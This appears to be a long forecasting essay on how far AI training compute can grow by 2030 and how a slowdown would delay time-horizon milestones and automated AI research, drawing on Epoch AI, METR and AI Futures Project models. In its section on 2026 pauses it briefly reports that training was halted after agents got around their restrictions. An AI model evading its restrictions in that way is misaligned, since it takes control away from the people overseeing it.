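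Past forecasts give reason to doubt any confident date for the slowdown. Carey overestimated how long the trend he studied could last, and CSET underestimated how long the following one could. Neither error changes the arithmetic, though, and in 2018 the largest run cost only about a ten-millionth of world output, which left a lot of room for error.

### Four limits for 2030

In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* estimated the largest training run that each of several physical constraints would allow by the end of the decade.

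| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site (1–5 gigawatts) | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP |
| Power across a network of US sites (2–45 gigawatts) | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 FLOP |
| Training data | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 FLOP |

The constraint in the last row arises because training proceeds in steps, and each step has to wait for the one before. Developers can do more work in parallel within a step, but beyond some point the extra work stops helping. Larger models therefore need more steps, all of which must fit within the time available for the run.

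Epoch AI concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, if developers were willing to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. That is about 10,000 times GPT-4's compute and 400 times Grok 4's. Epoch expected power to run short first, then chips. Two years of newer data on these constraints are now available.

### Capital spending

The hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, are on course for capital spending of almost $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Some of that pays for leases and power contracts, so it doesn't all become computing capacity this year. Total AI capital spending, including other spenders, is approaching $1 trillion a year.

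Epoch AI estimates that hyperscaler spending is growing about 70 percent a year. Better and cheaper chips contribute another factor of 1.49, so the amount of new computing power added each year is about 2.5 times the amount added the year before, which matches what chip makers have sold. But at 70 percent a year, spending of $1 trillion in 2026 would grow to more than $8 trillion in 2030, so this can't continue for very long either.

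The combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. To keep increasing their spending, they would then have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings.

Borrowing has so far worked as a way to pay for more compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examines Anthropic, which announced a $50 billion building programme in November 2025, when it had less than $9 billion in annual revenue. Lenders have since provided nearly $50 billion. About $35 billion of that pays for Google-designed chips, which a separate company owns and leases to Anthropic for five years, and the rest pays for data centres at five sites.

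The interest rates give some idea of how lenders see the risk. The chip maker Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of the chip loan if Anthropic stops paying, and the largest part of that pays 5.75 percent. Another $4.5 billion has no such promise and is repaid last. Investors were willing to lend that money too, but at a high rate of 8.5 percent.

Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for the next year or two. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts in the same way by 2028, and at the first deal's price the chips alone would cost up to $700 billion. But the loans depend on future revenue, and Broadcom, which guarantees them, also profits from the chips. If revenue fell short, the lenders and guarantors would probably pull back at the same time.

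### Power

A gigawatt is enough electricity for roughly a million US homes. Epoch AI worked out how many gigawatts a run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would need by scaling up from Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model from Meta:

1. Llama's training took 4 × 10^25 FLOP on 16,000 H100s, which needed 27 megawatts of capacity.
2. The 2030 run is 5,000 times larger.
3. Better chips should do four times as much work per watt by then, 8-bit arithmetic twice as much again, and a run three times as long spreads the work out. Together these cut the power needed 24-fold.
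4. The run therefore needs about 200 times Llama's power, or about 6 gigawatts.

That much power no longer looks far-fetched. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. Epoch AI estimates that AI power use is split about equally between training, experiments and serving customers. If OpenAI reaches 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 and uses a third for training, it could have 4 gigawatts for training, two thirds of what the 2030 run would need.

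However, no single site comes close to 6 gigawatts. New Carlisle has about 1.1 gigawatts, and even aluminium smelters rarely use more than about 1 gigawatt. A 6-gigawatt training run would have to span several sites, which developers have so far done only with smaller clusters.

A run of 10^31 FLOP, the amount in the 2031 row of the budget table, is another 50 times larger. With one more year of efficiency gains, it would need about 230 gigawatts for most of a year, or about half of average US power generation in 2023. A run that size might be affordable in 2031, but the grid almost certainly won't be able to power it.

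### Chips and memory

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Quarterly sales, measured in computing power, now grow about 2.5x a year, down from roughly 6x in 2023, when ChatGPT caused a surge in demand for chips. Epoch AI sees some sign of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect buyers waiting for Nvidia's next generation of chips.

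After a factory makes the silicon wafers for AI chips, a process called advanced packaging joins each processor to stacks of very fast memory. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expected packaging and memory to limit output growth to about 1.65x a year through 2027. He expected better chip designs to contribute another factor of 1.35, so total computing power would grow 2.25x a year. After 2027, he expected AI to need so much of the world's most advanced wafer production that output growth would drop to about 1.25x a year.

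His forecast has held up well, though it was slightly low. He projected a stock of 18 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 20 million. He also projected 100 million at the end of 2027, which the world will reach a few months sooner if sales keep growing 2.5x a year.

A run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP needs roughly 22 million H100-equivalents by Epoch AI's ratios. That is more than the world had at the end of 2025, but only about 4 percent of what it would have at the end of 2029, even if Dean is right about wafers. A shortage of chips therefore probably won't prevent such a run. A run of 10^31 FLOP would need more than a billion H100-equivalents, about 70 percent of what the world would have at the end of 2031 on the same assumptions.

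Growth in training compute also depends on the size of individual data centres. The computing power of the largest one grew 3.3x a year from August 2024 to mid-2026, but Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Memphis, before the second half of 2027. Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Using 8-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of the chips' top speed, it could do about 10^28 FLOP in 100 days. Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028, enough for about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months. If the compute used in the largest training run grew 5x a year from Grok 4, it would be within a factor of two of that figure at the end of 2028.

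### Runs that can't get much longer

Developers have lengthened their training runs by about 1.4x a year since 2020. This trend will stop because chips and methods keep improving during a long run, and a competitor who starts later can use the better ones.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date and starts training d years before it. A longer run does more work in proportion to d. But starting earlier means older technology. Epoch AI takes algorithms to improve 3x a year and hardware 1.35x, or 4.05x together, so the useful result is proportional to

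d / 4.05^d

This is largest when d = 1 / ln(4.05), or 0.71 years (about 8.6 months). If the trend continues, the longest runs will reach this length in May 2027, with a 90 percent interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Faster progress, including in algorithms, makes the best length shorter.

Longer training runs contribute a factor of 1.4 to the 5x annual growth in training compute. Once runs stop getting longer, compute would grow about 3.6x a year unless developers add chips faster. They may well do so, but adding chips requires upfront spending that extending a run by a month does not.

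### Projects that take longer to build

Larger clusters also take longer to plan and build. Epoch AI has estimated how lead times grow with the size of the investment:

| Investment in compute | Main task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
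| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building a new advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold expansion adds about a year to lead times. This slows growth because investors usually pay for one expansion at a time and see what it earns before deciding on the next, so a longer wait for each result delays every later step. OpenAI's stock of compute was worth about $15 billion in 2025. At its past growth rate of 2.2x a year, it would reach $1 trillion around 2030, but with longer lead times it would get there around 2035.

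So far the delay hasn't appeared. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, around three times the 2025 figure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Publications*. Gigawatt data centres take about 2.1 years to build, at the short end of the range in the table, and xAI finished the first stage of its Memphis site in 122 days. When Epoch AI made the estimate, it expected Hyperion in late 2029 or 2030, but most of the site's capacity is now due nearly two years earlier.

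Companies can pay to shorten their wait in a queue, and investors have not waited for the results of one step before funding the next. The last row of the table matters most. Once a single laboratory's investment in compute reaches about $300 billion, Epoch AI expects that upgrading existing chip factories may no longer be enough, and building a new one takes four to five years.

### Taking a larger share of the world's chips

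Leading laboratories have increased their computing power faster than the AI industry as a whole. OpenAI's computing power grew about 4x a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute grew about 3x in 2025. A company can outgrow the industry only by taking a larger share of the total, which cannot exceed 100 percent.

The leading developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total for a while, because they still use only part of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five best-equipped developers used less than half. The rest runs things like recommendation systems, smaller companies' models and image generators. If OpenAI and Anthropic start at 20 percent and keep growing 4x a year against the world's 3x, they will double their share in two and a half years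 and reach 80 percent within five. They will run out of room sooner if Google, Meta and xAI also increase their shares.

After that, the leaders' compute can grow only as fast as the world makes chips. Sustaining 4x growth a year would then require capital spending to rise about 2.7x a year, even if chips keep improving at their current rate. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would reach about a sixth of world output by 2030. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI has begun to speed up economic growth dramatically. It does not expect progress to stop, since even flat spending adds new chips every year.

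Individual training runs can also outgrow the supply of AI chips for a while by using a larger share of it. In September 2025, the largest runs used only about 2.5 percent of the world's AI chips while they ran, according to a footnote in Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*. Once runs stop getting longer, that share would double every year if training compute grew 5x a year and the chip supply grew 2.5x. A single run would need every AI chip in the world after a little over five years, and well before then it would leave too few for customers and experiments.

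### Has the 2030 projection changed?

Epoch AI's later projection is slightly higher than its 2024 figure of 2 × 10^29 FLOP and broadly supports it. *AI in 2030*, a 2025 Epoch AI report that Google DeepMind commissioned, projects that the largest models of 2030 will use 1,000 times the compute of the largest in September 2025. If that model is Grok 4, the result is 5 × 10^29 FLOP. The necessary clusters would cost about $200 billion each. The 2.5x gap between the two figures means very little, because the 2024 figure is an estimate of what supply would allow, while the 2025 figure mainly extends the trend.

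The May 2026 analysis of laboratories' share is more cautious in tone, but the slowdown it describes would come mostly around the end of the decade or later. It suggests that compute would reach 2 × 10^29 near the end of the period of fast growth.

### The pauses of 2026

Safety incidents interrupted training several times in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after agents got around their restrictions.

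If compute grows 5x a year, a one-month delay leaves the largest run about 13 percent smaller than it would have been on trend, and a six-month delay leaves it 55 percent smaller. Both losses are small compared with the gaps in the tables above. Construction also continues while training is paused, so the next run can start on a larger cluster and make up some of the difference. By mid-November, Epoch AI had tested a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

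A long government-enforced pause could slow compute growth, particularly if it discouraged investors. Epoch AI lists tight regulation and a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons for growth to leave its trend before 2030. Spending figures do not yet show the effect of either.

### Which requirements are within reach

An existing data centre could do a run of about 10^28 FLOP. That covers the requirement implied by the 32-year survey forecast and comes within a factor of two of the one implied by the 36-year forecast. A run of 2 to 5 × 10^29 FLOP looks feasible around 2030, and 10^30 FLOP is plausible a year or two later if investors remain willing to pay for it. A run of 10^31 FLOP would cost about 1 percent of world output and need half the electricity of the US, so fast growth will probably end before compute reaches that level.

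Most of the direct estimates assume the algorithms of 2020, so the next table adjusts them to show the compute that would be needed in 2030, using a central and a low rate of algorithmic progress.

| Estimate | Original requirement | In 2030, if algorithms improve 3x a year | In 2030, at 2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 10^31 FLOP | 2 × 10^26 | 10^28 |
| Direct Approach, central | 3 × 10^31 | 10^28 | 2 × 10^29 |
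| Genome anchor | 3 × 10^33 | 5 × 10^28 | 3 × 10^30 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 5 × 10^29 | 3 × 10^31 |
| Direct Approach, upper bound | 10^34 | 5 × 10^30 | 8 × 10^31 |
| Davidson | 10^36 | 2 × 10^31 | 10^33 |
| Long horizon | 10^38 | 2 × 10^33 | 10^35 |
| Evolution anchor | 10^41 | 2 × 10^36 | 10^38 |

At 3x a year, developers could meet the requirements in the first four rows by about 2030, though they would only just meet the fourth. At 2x, they could meet only the first two. The medium-horizon estimate, which is at the centre of Cotra's forecast, is therefore either barely within reach by then or about 60 times too large, depending on a growth rate that nobody has measured well.

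At either rate, compute would not reach the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor, or the 10^43 FLOP implied by the 142-year forecast before the fast growth ends. If compute reached 10^31 FLOP in 2031 and then grew 1.5x a year, it would reach 10^43 FLOP around the end of the century.

The exception is if the economy grows far faster than it does today. Carey and Epoch AI both allow for such growth, though AI would have to cause it. Developers could then afford runs well beyond 10^31 FLOP within a few years, but only after much smaller runs had produced AI capable of transforming the economy.

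## What happens to the forecasts if compute growth slows?

If training compute grows more slowly from the early 2030s, the delay to human-level AI depends on how much of AI's progress comes from compute and whether algorithms would keep improving without more compute. Researchers have estimated the delay for one measure of progress, METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete with a stated reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

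### How METR measures time horizons

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For the rest, it estimates the time.
2. It runs an AI agent on each task six times.
3. It fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
4. The 50 percent horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The 80 percent horizon is shorter, because agents are more reliable on short tasks.

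METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI with a two-hour horizon can't do every two-hour task. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. A computer can score them, and the people timed on them know no more about the background than a new employee would. Agents do worse on messier work, so a one-month horizon would not amount to human-level AI.

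*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. METR (2026) repeated the measurement with a larger set of 228 tasks.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17x |

Some of the acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. With the old tasks, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days. The new tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, which made the line between them steeper.

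### Why halving compute growth would halve horizon growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, link the horizon to compute with a two-part model. In the first part, the horizon depends on effective compute, A × C, where C is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. The second part describes how algorithms improve:

yearly gain in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

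E is the compute that developers spend on experiments. A higher λ means that extra experiments bring more progress, and a higher β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Researchers' labour is missing from the formula because Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute for experiments is the bottleneck. The result follows in four steps:

1. Dividing the formula by A shows that the growth rate of algorithms is proportional to E^λ / A^β.
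2. For that rate to hold steady, the top of the fraction has to grow as fast as the bottom. Algorithms therefore settle at λ/β times the growth rate of experiment compute.
3. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a developer's compute, both grow at the same rate g. Effective compute then grows at (1 + λ/β) × g.
4. Compute and the horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. In this model, that means the horizon is proportional to effective compute raised to a fixed power γ, so it grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

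The growth rate of the horizon is g multiplied by a constant, so halving g halves that rate. These growth rates are logarithmic, so half of 4x a year is 2x a year, because two years at 2x give the same increase as one year at 4x.

The paper's values are about 0.45 for γ and 0.95 for λ/β. The table applies them to several rates of compute growth. The last column starts from a 16-hour horizon and counts a working month as 168 hours.

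| Compute growth a year | Horizon doubles every | Time from 16 hours to one month |
|---|---|---|
| 4x | 7 months | 1.9 years |
| 3x | 9 months | 2.4 years |
| 2x | 14 months | 3.8 years |
| 1.5x | 23 months | 6.6 years |

The first row roughly matches METR's trend since 2019. The last row uses the rate at which compute could grow once spending stops outgrowing the economy.

The proportional result applies only after algorithms have had time to adjust. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but more and more slowly. Whitfill and colleagues also added human researchers to the formula. If the number of researchers keeps growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

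### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the model is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute when the algorithms stay the same, and the slope should be the same for different sets of algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within each family, the developer trained models of different sizes using nearly the same methods.

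A single slope fitted to 30 data points explained about 91 percent of the variation within each group of results (R² = 0.906). But the largest models fell below the line, possibly because Meta trained every Llama model on the same text regardless of size, leaving the biggest with too little text to make full use of its compute. Adjusting for this raised the R² to 0.949.

Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive, because they had only two model families and some levelling off remained. They also estimated most of the time horizons from scores on other benchmarks. They measured Llama's directly, but less carefully than METR usually does.

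A more serious limitation is that the test does not address the model's more disputed assumption, that better algorithms depend on compute for experiments. It supports only a stable relationship between training compute and the horizon when algorithms stay the same.

With γ at 0.45, ten times the training compute lengthens the horizon 2.8-fold. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* gives a fivefold increase, which may include some of the gain from better algorithms.

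### How long the delays would be

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, which The Information reported in September 2025, and assumed that the price of compute would keep falling at its past rate. On that path, OpenAI's compute grows at about its old pace until 2028 and then more slowly. They compared the resulting time horizons with a simple extension of METR's trend.

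| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month tasks at 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months until the start of 2029 and every 14 months after that. A milestone that the old trend would reach at the start of 2029 is not delayed. One due a year later arrives a year late, and one due in 2033 arrives in 2037. The 80 percent horizon reaches any given length later than the 50 percent horizon, so more of its growth to that length happens after the slowdown.

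The delays would be even longer if the levelling off in the Llama and Qwen results is real. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve in place of the straight line, which raised the R² to 0.972. With that curve, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

The dates for reaching the direct estimates of the requirement also depend on better algorithms, so a compute slowdown would delay them for the same reason. Suppose the largest run reaches 10^31 FLOP in 2031, training compute then grows 1.5x a year, and algorithms have improved 3x a year since 2020. If algorithms keep improving at that rate, effective compute reaches the evolution anchor around 2038. If their progress slows along with compute growth, as in this model, it reaches the anchor in about 2045. The date for the long-horizon anchor moves less, from 2034 to 2036, because that anchor requires less compute.

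### Did compute growth speed up after 2024?

Horizons have doubled 2.2 times as often since 2024 as they have on average since 2019, which is a problem for the model. Under the model, compute should have started doubling 2.2 times as often too. If compute was growing 4x a year before, its growth should have jumped to about 21x a year.

Nothing suggests a jump of that size. Recent estimates of growth are still about 3x to 5x a year. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that data on training compute since 2024 is scarce, but a fivefold error in the growth rate would be hard to miss.

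Daniel Kokotajlo has a plausible explanation in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). In 2024, companies began to expand reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Reinforcement learning started as a small share of training compute, so it could grow much faster than the total. If its share rose from 1 percent to 50 percent, that alone would be a 50-fold increase. After that, the share could at most double, so reinforcement learning could grow little faster than total compute. Kokotajlo expected the trend to start returning to its long-run average around the end of 2025, and *METR Time Horizons* predicts the same for 2026 or 2027.

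If this is right, compute and horizons are still linked, but total compute is too crude a measure when developers are shifting compute to a more productive use. But the explanation came after the acceleration, so the test is whether growth now slows.

METR can't yet reliably measure a one-month time horizon, which is about ten times longer than the limit of its current tasks. When it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Even shorter horizons are uncertain. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729 minutes.

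The forecast depends heavily on the doubling time. Starting from Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes in late 2025, a doubling time of 196 days gives a one-month horizon in mid-2028. A doubling time of 89 days gives early 2027, before the projected slowdown begins, so the slowdown wouldn't delay that milestone.

The forecast assumes that OpenAI's spending on compute will rise fast until about 2028, and so far, as of 2026, it has. If OpenAI spends more after 2028 than it projected in 2025, the delays will be shorter.

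### Could AI researchers make up for missing compute?

Whitfill and colleagues explicitly assume that AI systems will not become good enough at AI research to keep progress going without more compute. Their forecast applies only until AI systems reach that point.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that Kokotajlo leads, has modelled the possibility in three stages:

1. AI takes over the coding at a leading company. The model extends METR's trend to estimate when, and adjusts it for slower growth in compute and for help from AI.
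2. AI catches up with the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.
3. AI does all the research and improves itself.

Experiments need compute in this model too, and as coding takes less effort, compute becomes the main bottleneck. But better research taste gets more out of each experiment, so progress can continue with the same number of chips. The result depends on whether taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find.

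To test this, the project held compute fixed in the third stage, let only taste improve, and measured how long each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed would take. In the median case, each doubling takes 20 percent longer than the one before, so if the first takes a year, ten take 26 years. The doublings get faster in 38 percent of simulations, and in 17 percent each takes less than about 70 percent as long as the one before. At 70 percent, ten doublings take a little over three years if the first takes a year.

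By this estimate, progress that accelerates without more compute is quite possible but less likely than not. It would also begin only after AI had replaced human researchers, which requires compute. With one set of Kokotajlo's inputs, the model forecasts that AI will fully automate coding in 2030. If compute for training and experiments stops growing at the start of 2027, the date moves to 2039, so progress that would have taken three years takes twelve. The length of the delay depends heavily on when growth stops.

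According to the project, data supports only some of the inputs behind these figures, and the rest are intuition. Its previous model left out experiment compute, and including it pushed the forecast for the automation of coding back by about a year. The assumed trend in horizons matters even more. With Kokotajlo's other inputs, a steady exponential gives 2034 at the old doubling time and 2030 at the more recent one of about four months.

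In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Part of that shift came from a change in measurement, the switch to METR's new set of tasks. A later update from the project shortened the timelines slightly again. Neither change is much evidence about whether progress could continue on fixed compute, because both concern when automation arrives.

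### How strong the feedback is now

Even full automation of AI research wouldn't guarantee that progress speeds up. Each improvement in AI has to produce enough extra research to bring about the next improvement at least as quickly. Cunningham and colleagues work out how much is enough, with the growth of compute and human labour set to zero. Three numbers multiplied together have to exceed 1:

- The return to research. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a return of 1.
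- The effect of better algorithms on capability. Here the estimate is 6.5, in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index for each 2.7-fold gain in efficiency. Tripling efficiency is therefore worth about seven points.
- The effect of capability on research effort, meaning how much more research a company gets done for each extra point.

The first two factors multiply to 6.5, so the third has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15 percent per point of capability. That means a gain of seven points would have to roughly triple research effort, which would then be enough for the next tripling of efficiency.

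Cunningham and colleagues put the actual figure at about 9 percent a point, based on a fourfold gain over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the evidence that AI sped up engineering was inconclusive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain, and Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate.

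Below the threshold, feedback still speeds up progress. But if its strength stays constant, long-run progress in their equations is proportional to the growth in compute and people, so halving the growth of both would still halve progress. Whitfill's main result therefore doesn't require experiment compute to be the only input. It can hold even with a good deal of AI-assisted research, provided the feedback is too weak to sustain itself.

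But the feedback is probably getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for Claude models released in 2025.

Other evidence suggests that AI agents doing research run out of useful ideas quickly. When METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, they found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at about $2,500 for each 1 percent increase in training speed. More labour from agents like these wouldn't replace much compute.

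We can't tell from the speed of progress alone whether AI research has become self-sustaining. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) derives a similar threshold and finds that a system can cross it before any acceleration is visible. Progress can also be rapid in a system that hasn't crossed it. So the shorter doubling times since 2024 are compatible with either view.

### How much do experiments depend on compute?

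The dispute is about whether a large amount of AI labour can make up for a shortage of chips. Developers currently use a lot of compute for research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, and the rest to experiments. AI workers could design many more experiments, but they would still need chips to run them. However, they might choose better experiments, or find questions that small ones can answer.

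Nobody has good evidence on how far research labour and compute can substitute for each other. An attempt to estimate this from changes in their relative cost was inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Such a survey would be cheap, but its results would still be managers' opinions.

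Some improvements also need large training runs before they are worth anything. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for initial training have improved 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the scale of the leading models. In an extreme version of this pattern, capability is proportional to

min(A, T) × T

where T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better algorithms add nothing until compute catches up, and even a brilliant AI researcher would make no further progress on a fixed number of chips.

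But researchers may have found methods that suit large training runs because they expected runs to be large. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work at a fixed scale, as university groups already do. The past difference between 1.5x and 2.5x could therefore exaggerate how much a slowdown would reduce progress.

If a company loses nine tenths of its research and training compute and gets no more, progress takes about six times as long as it would with compute frozen at the full amount, according to a modified version of the AI Futures model. The 80 percent range is 3.5 to 8 times as long.

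The calculation assumes that a new algorithm improves only the training that comes after it. The usual definition of effective compute multiplies all past training by the efficiency of today's algorithms, which would understate the effect of the cut by treating old training runs as if they had improved too. Progress is ten times slower right after the cut, then recovers somewhat as better algorithms make the remaining compute more effective.

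The sixfold figure assumes that research effort depends almost entirely on compute for experiments, and the estimate of that dependence comes from a poll of AI researchers. If AI labour could replace more of the compute, the slowdown would be smaller. The calculation also treats all training as one continuous run, so a company that had to train a new model from scratch on a tenth of the chips would lose more time than calculated.

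Whitfill and colleagues also take OpenAI's spending as given, although it depends partly on AI progress. The stronger that progress is in the next few years, the later the slowdown could come.

AI research could also speed up without bringing human-level AI much closer. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining progress is more likely to come first in narrow areas, especially those where a computer can check the work, such as programming and mathematics. METR's tasks are mostly of this kind. Time horizons could then rise steeply on fixed compute while AI remained weak at work that is harder to score.
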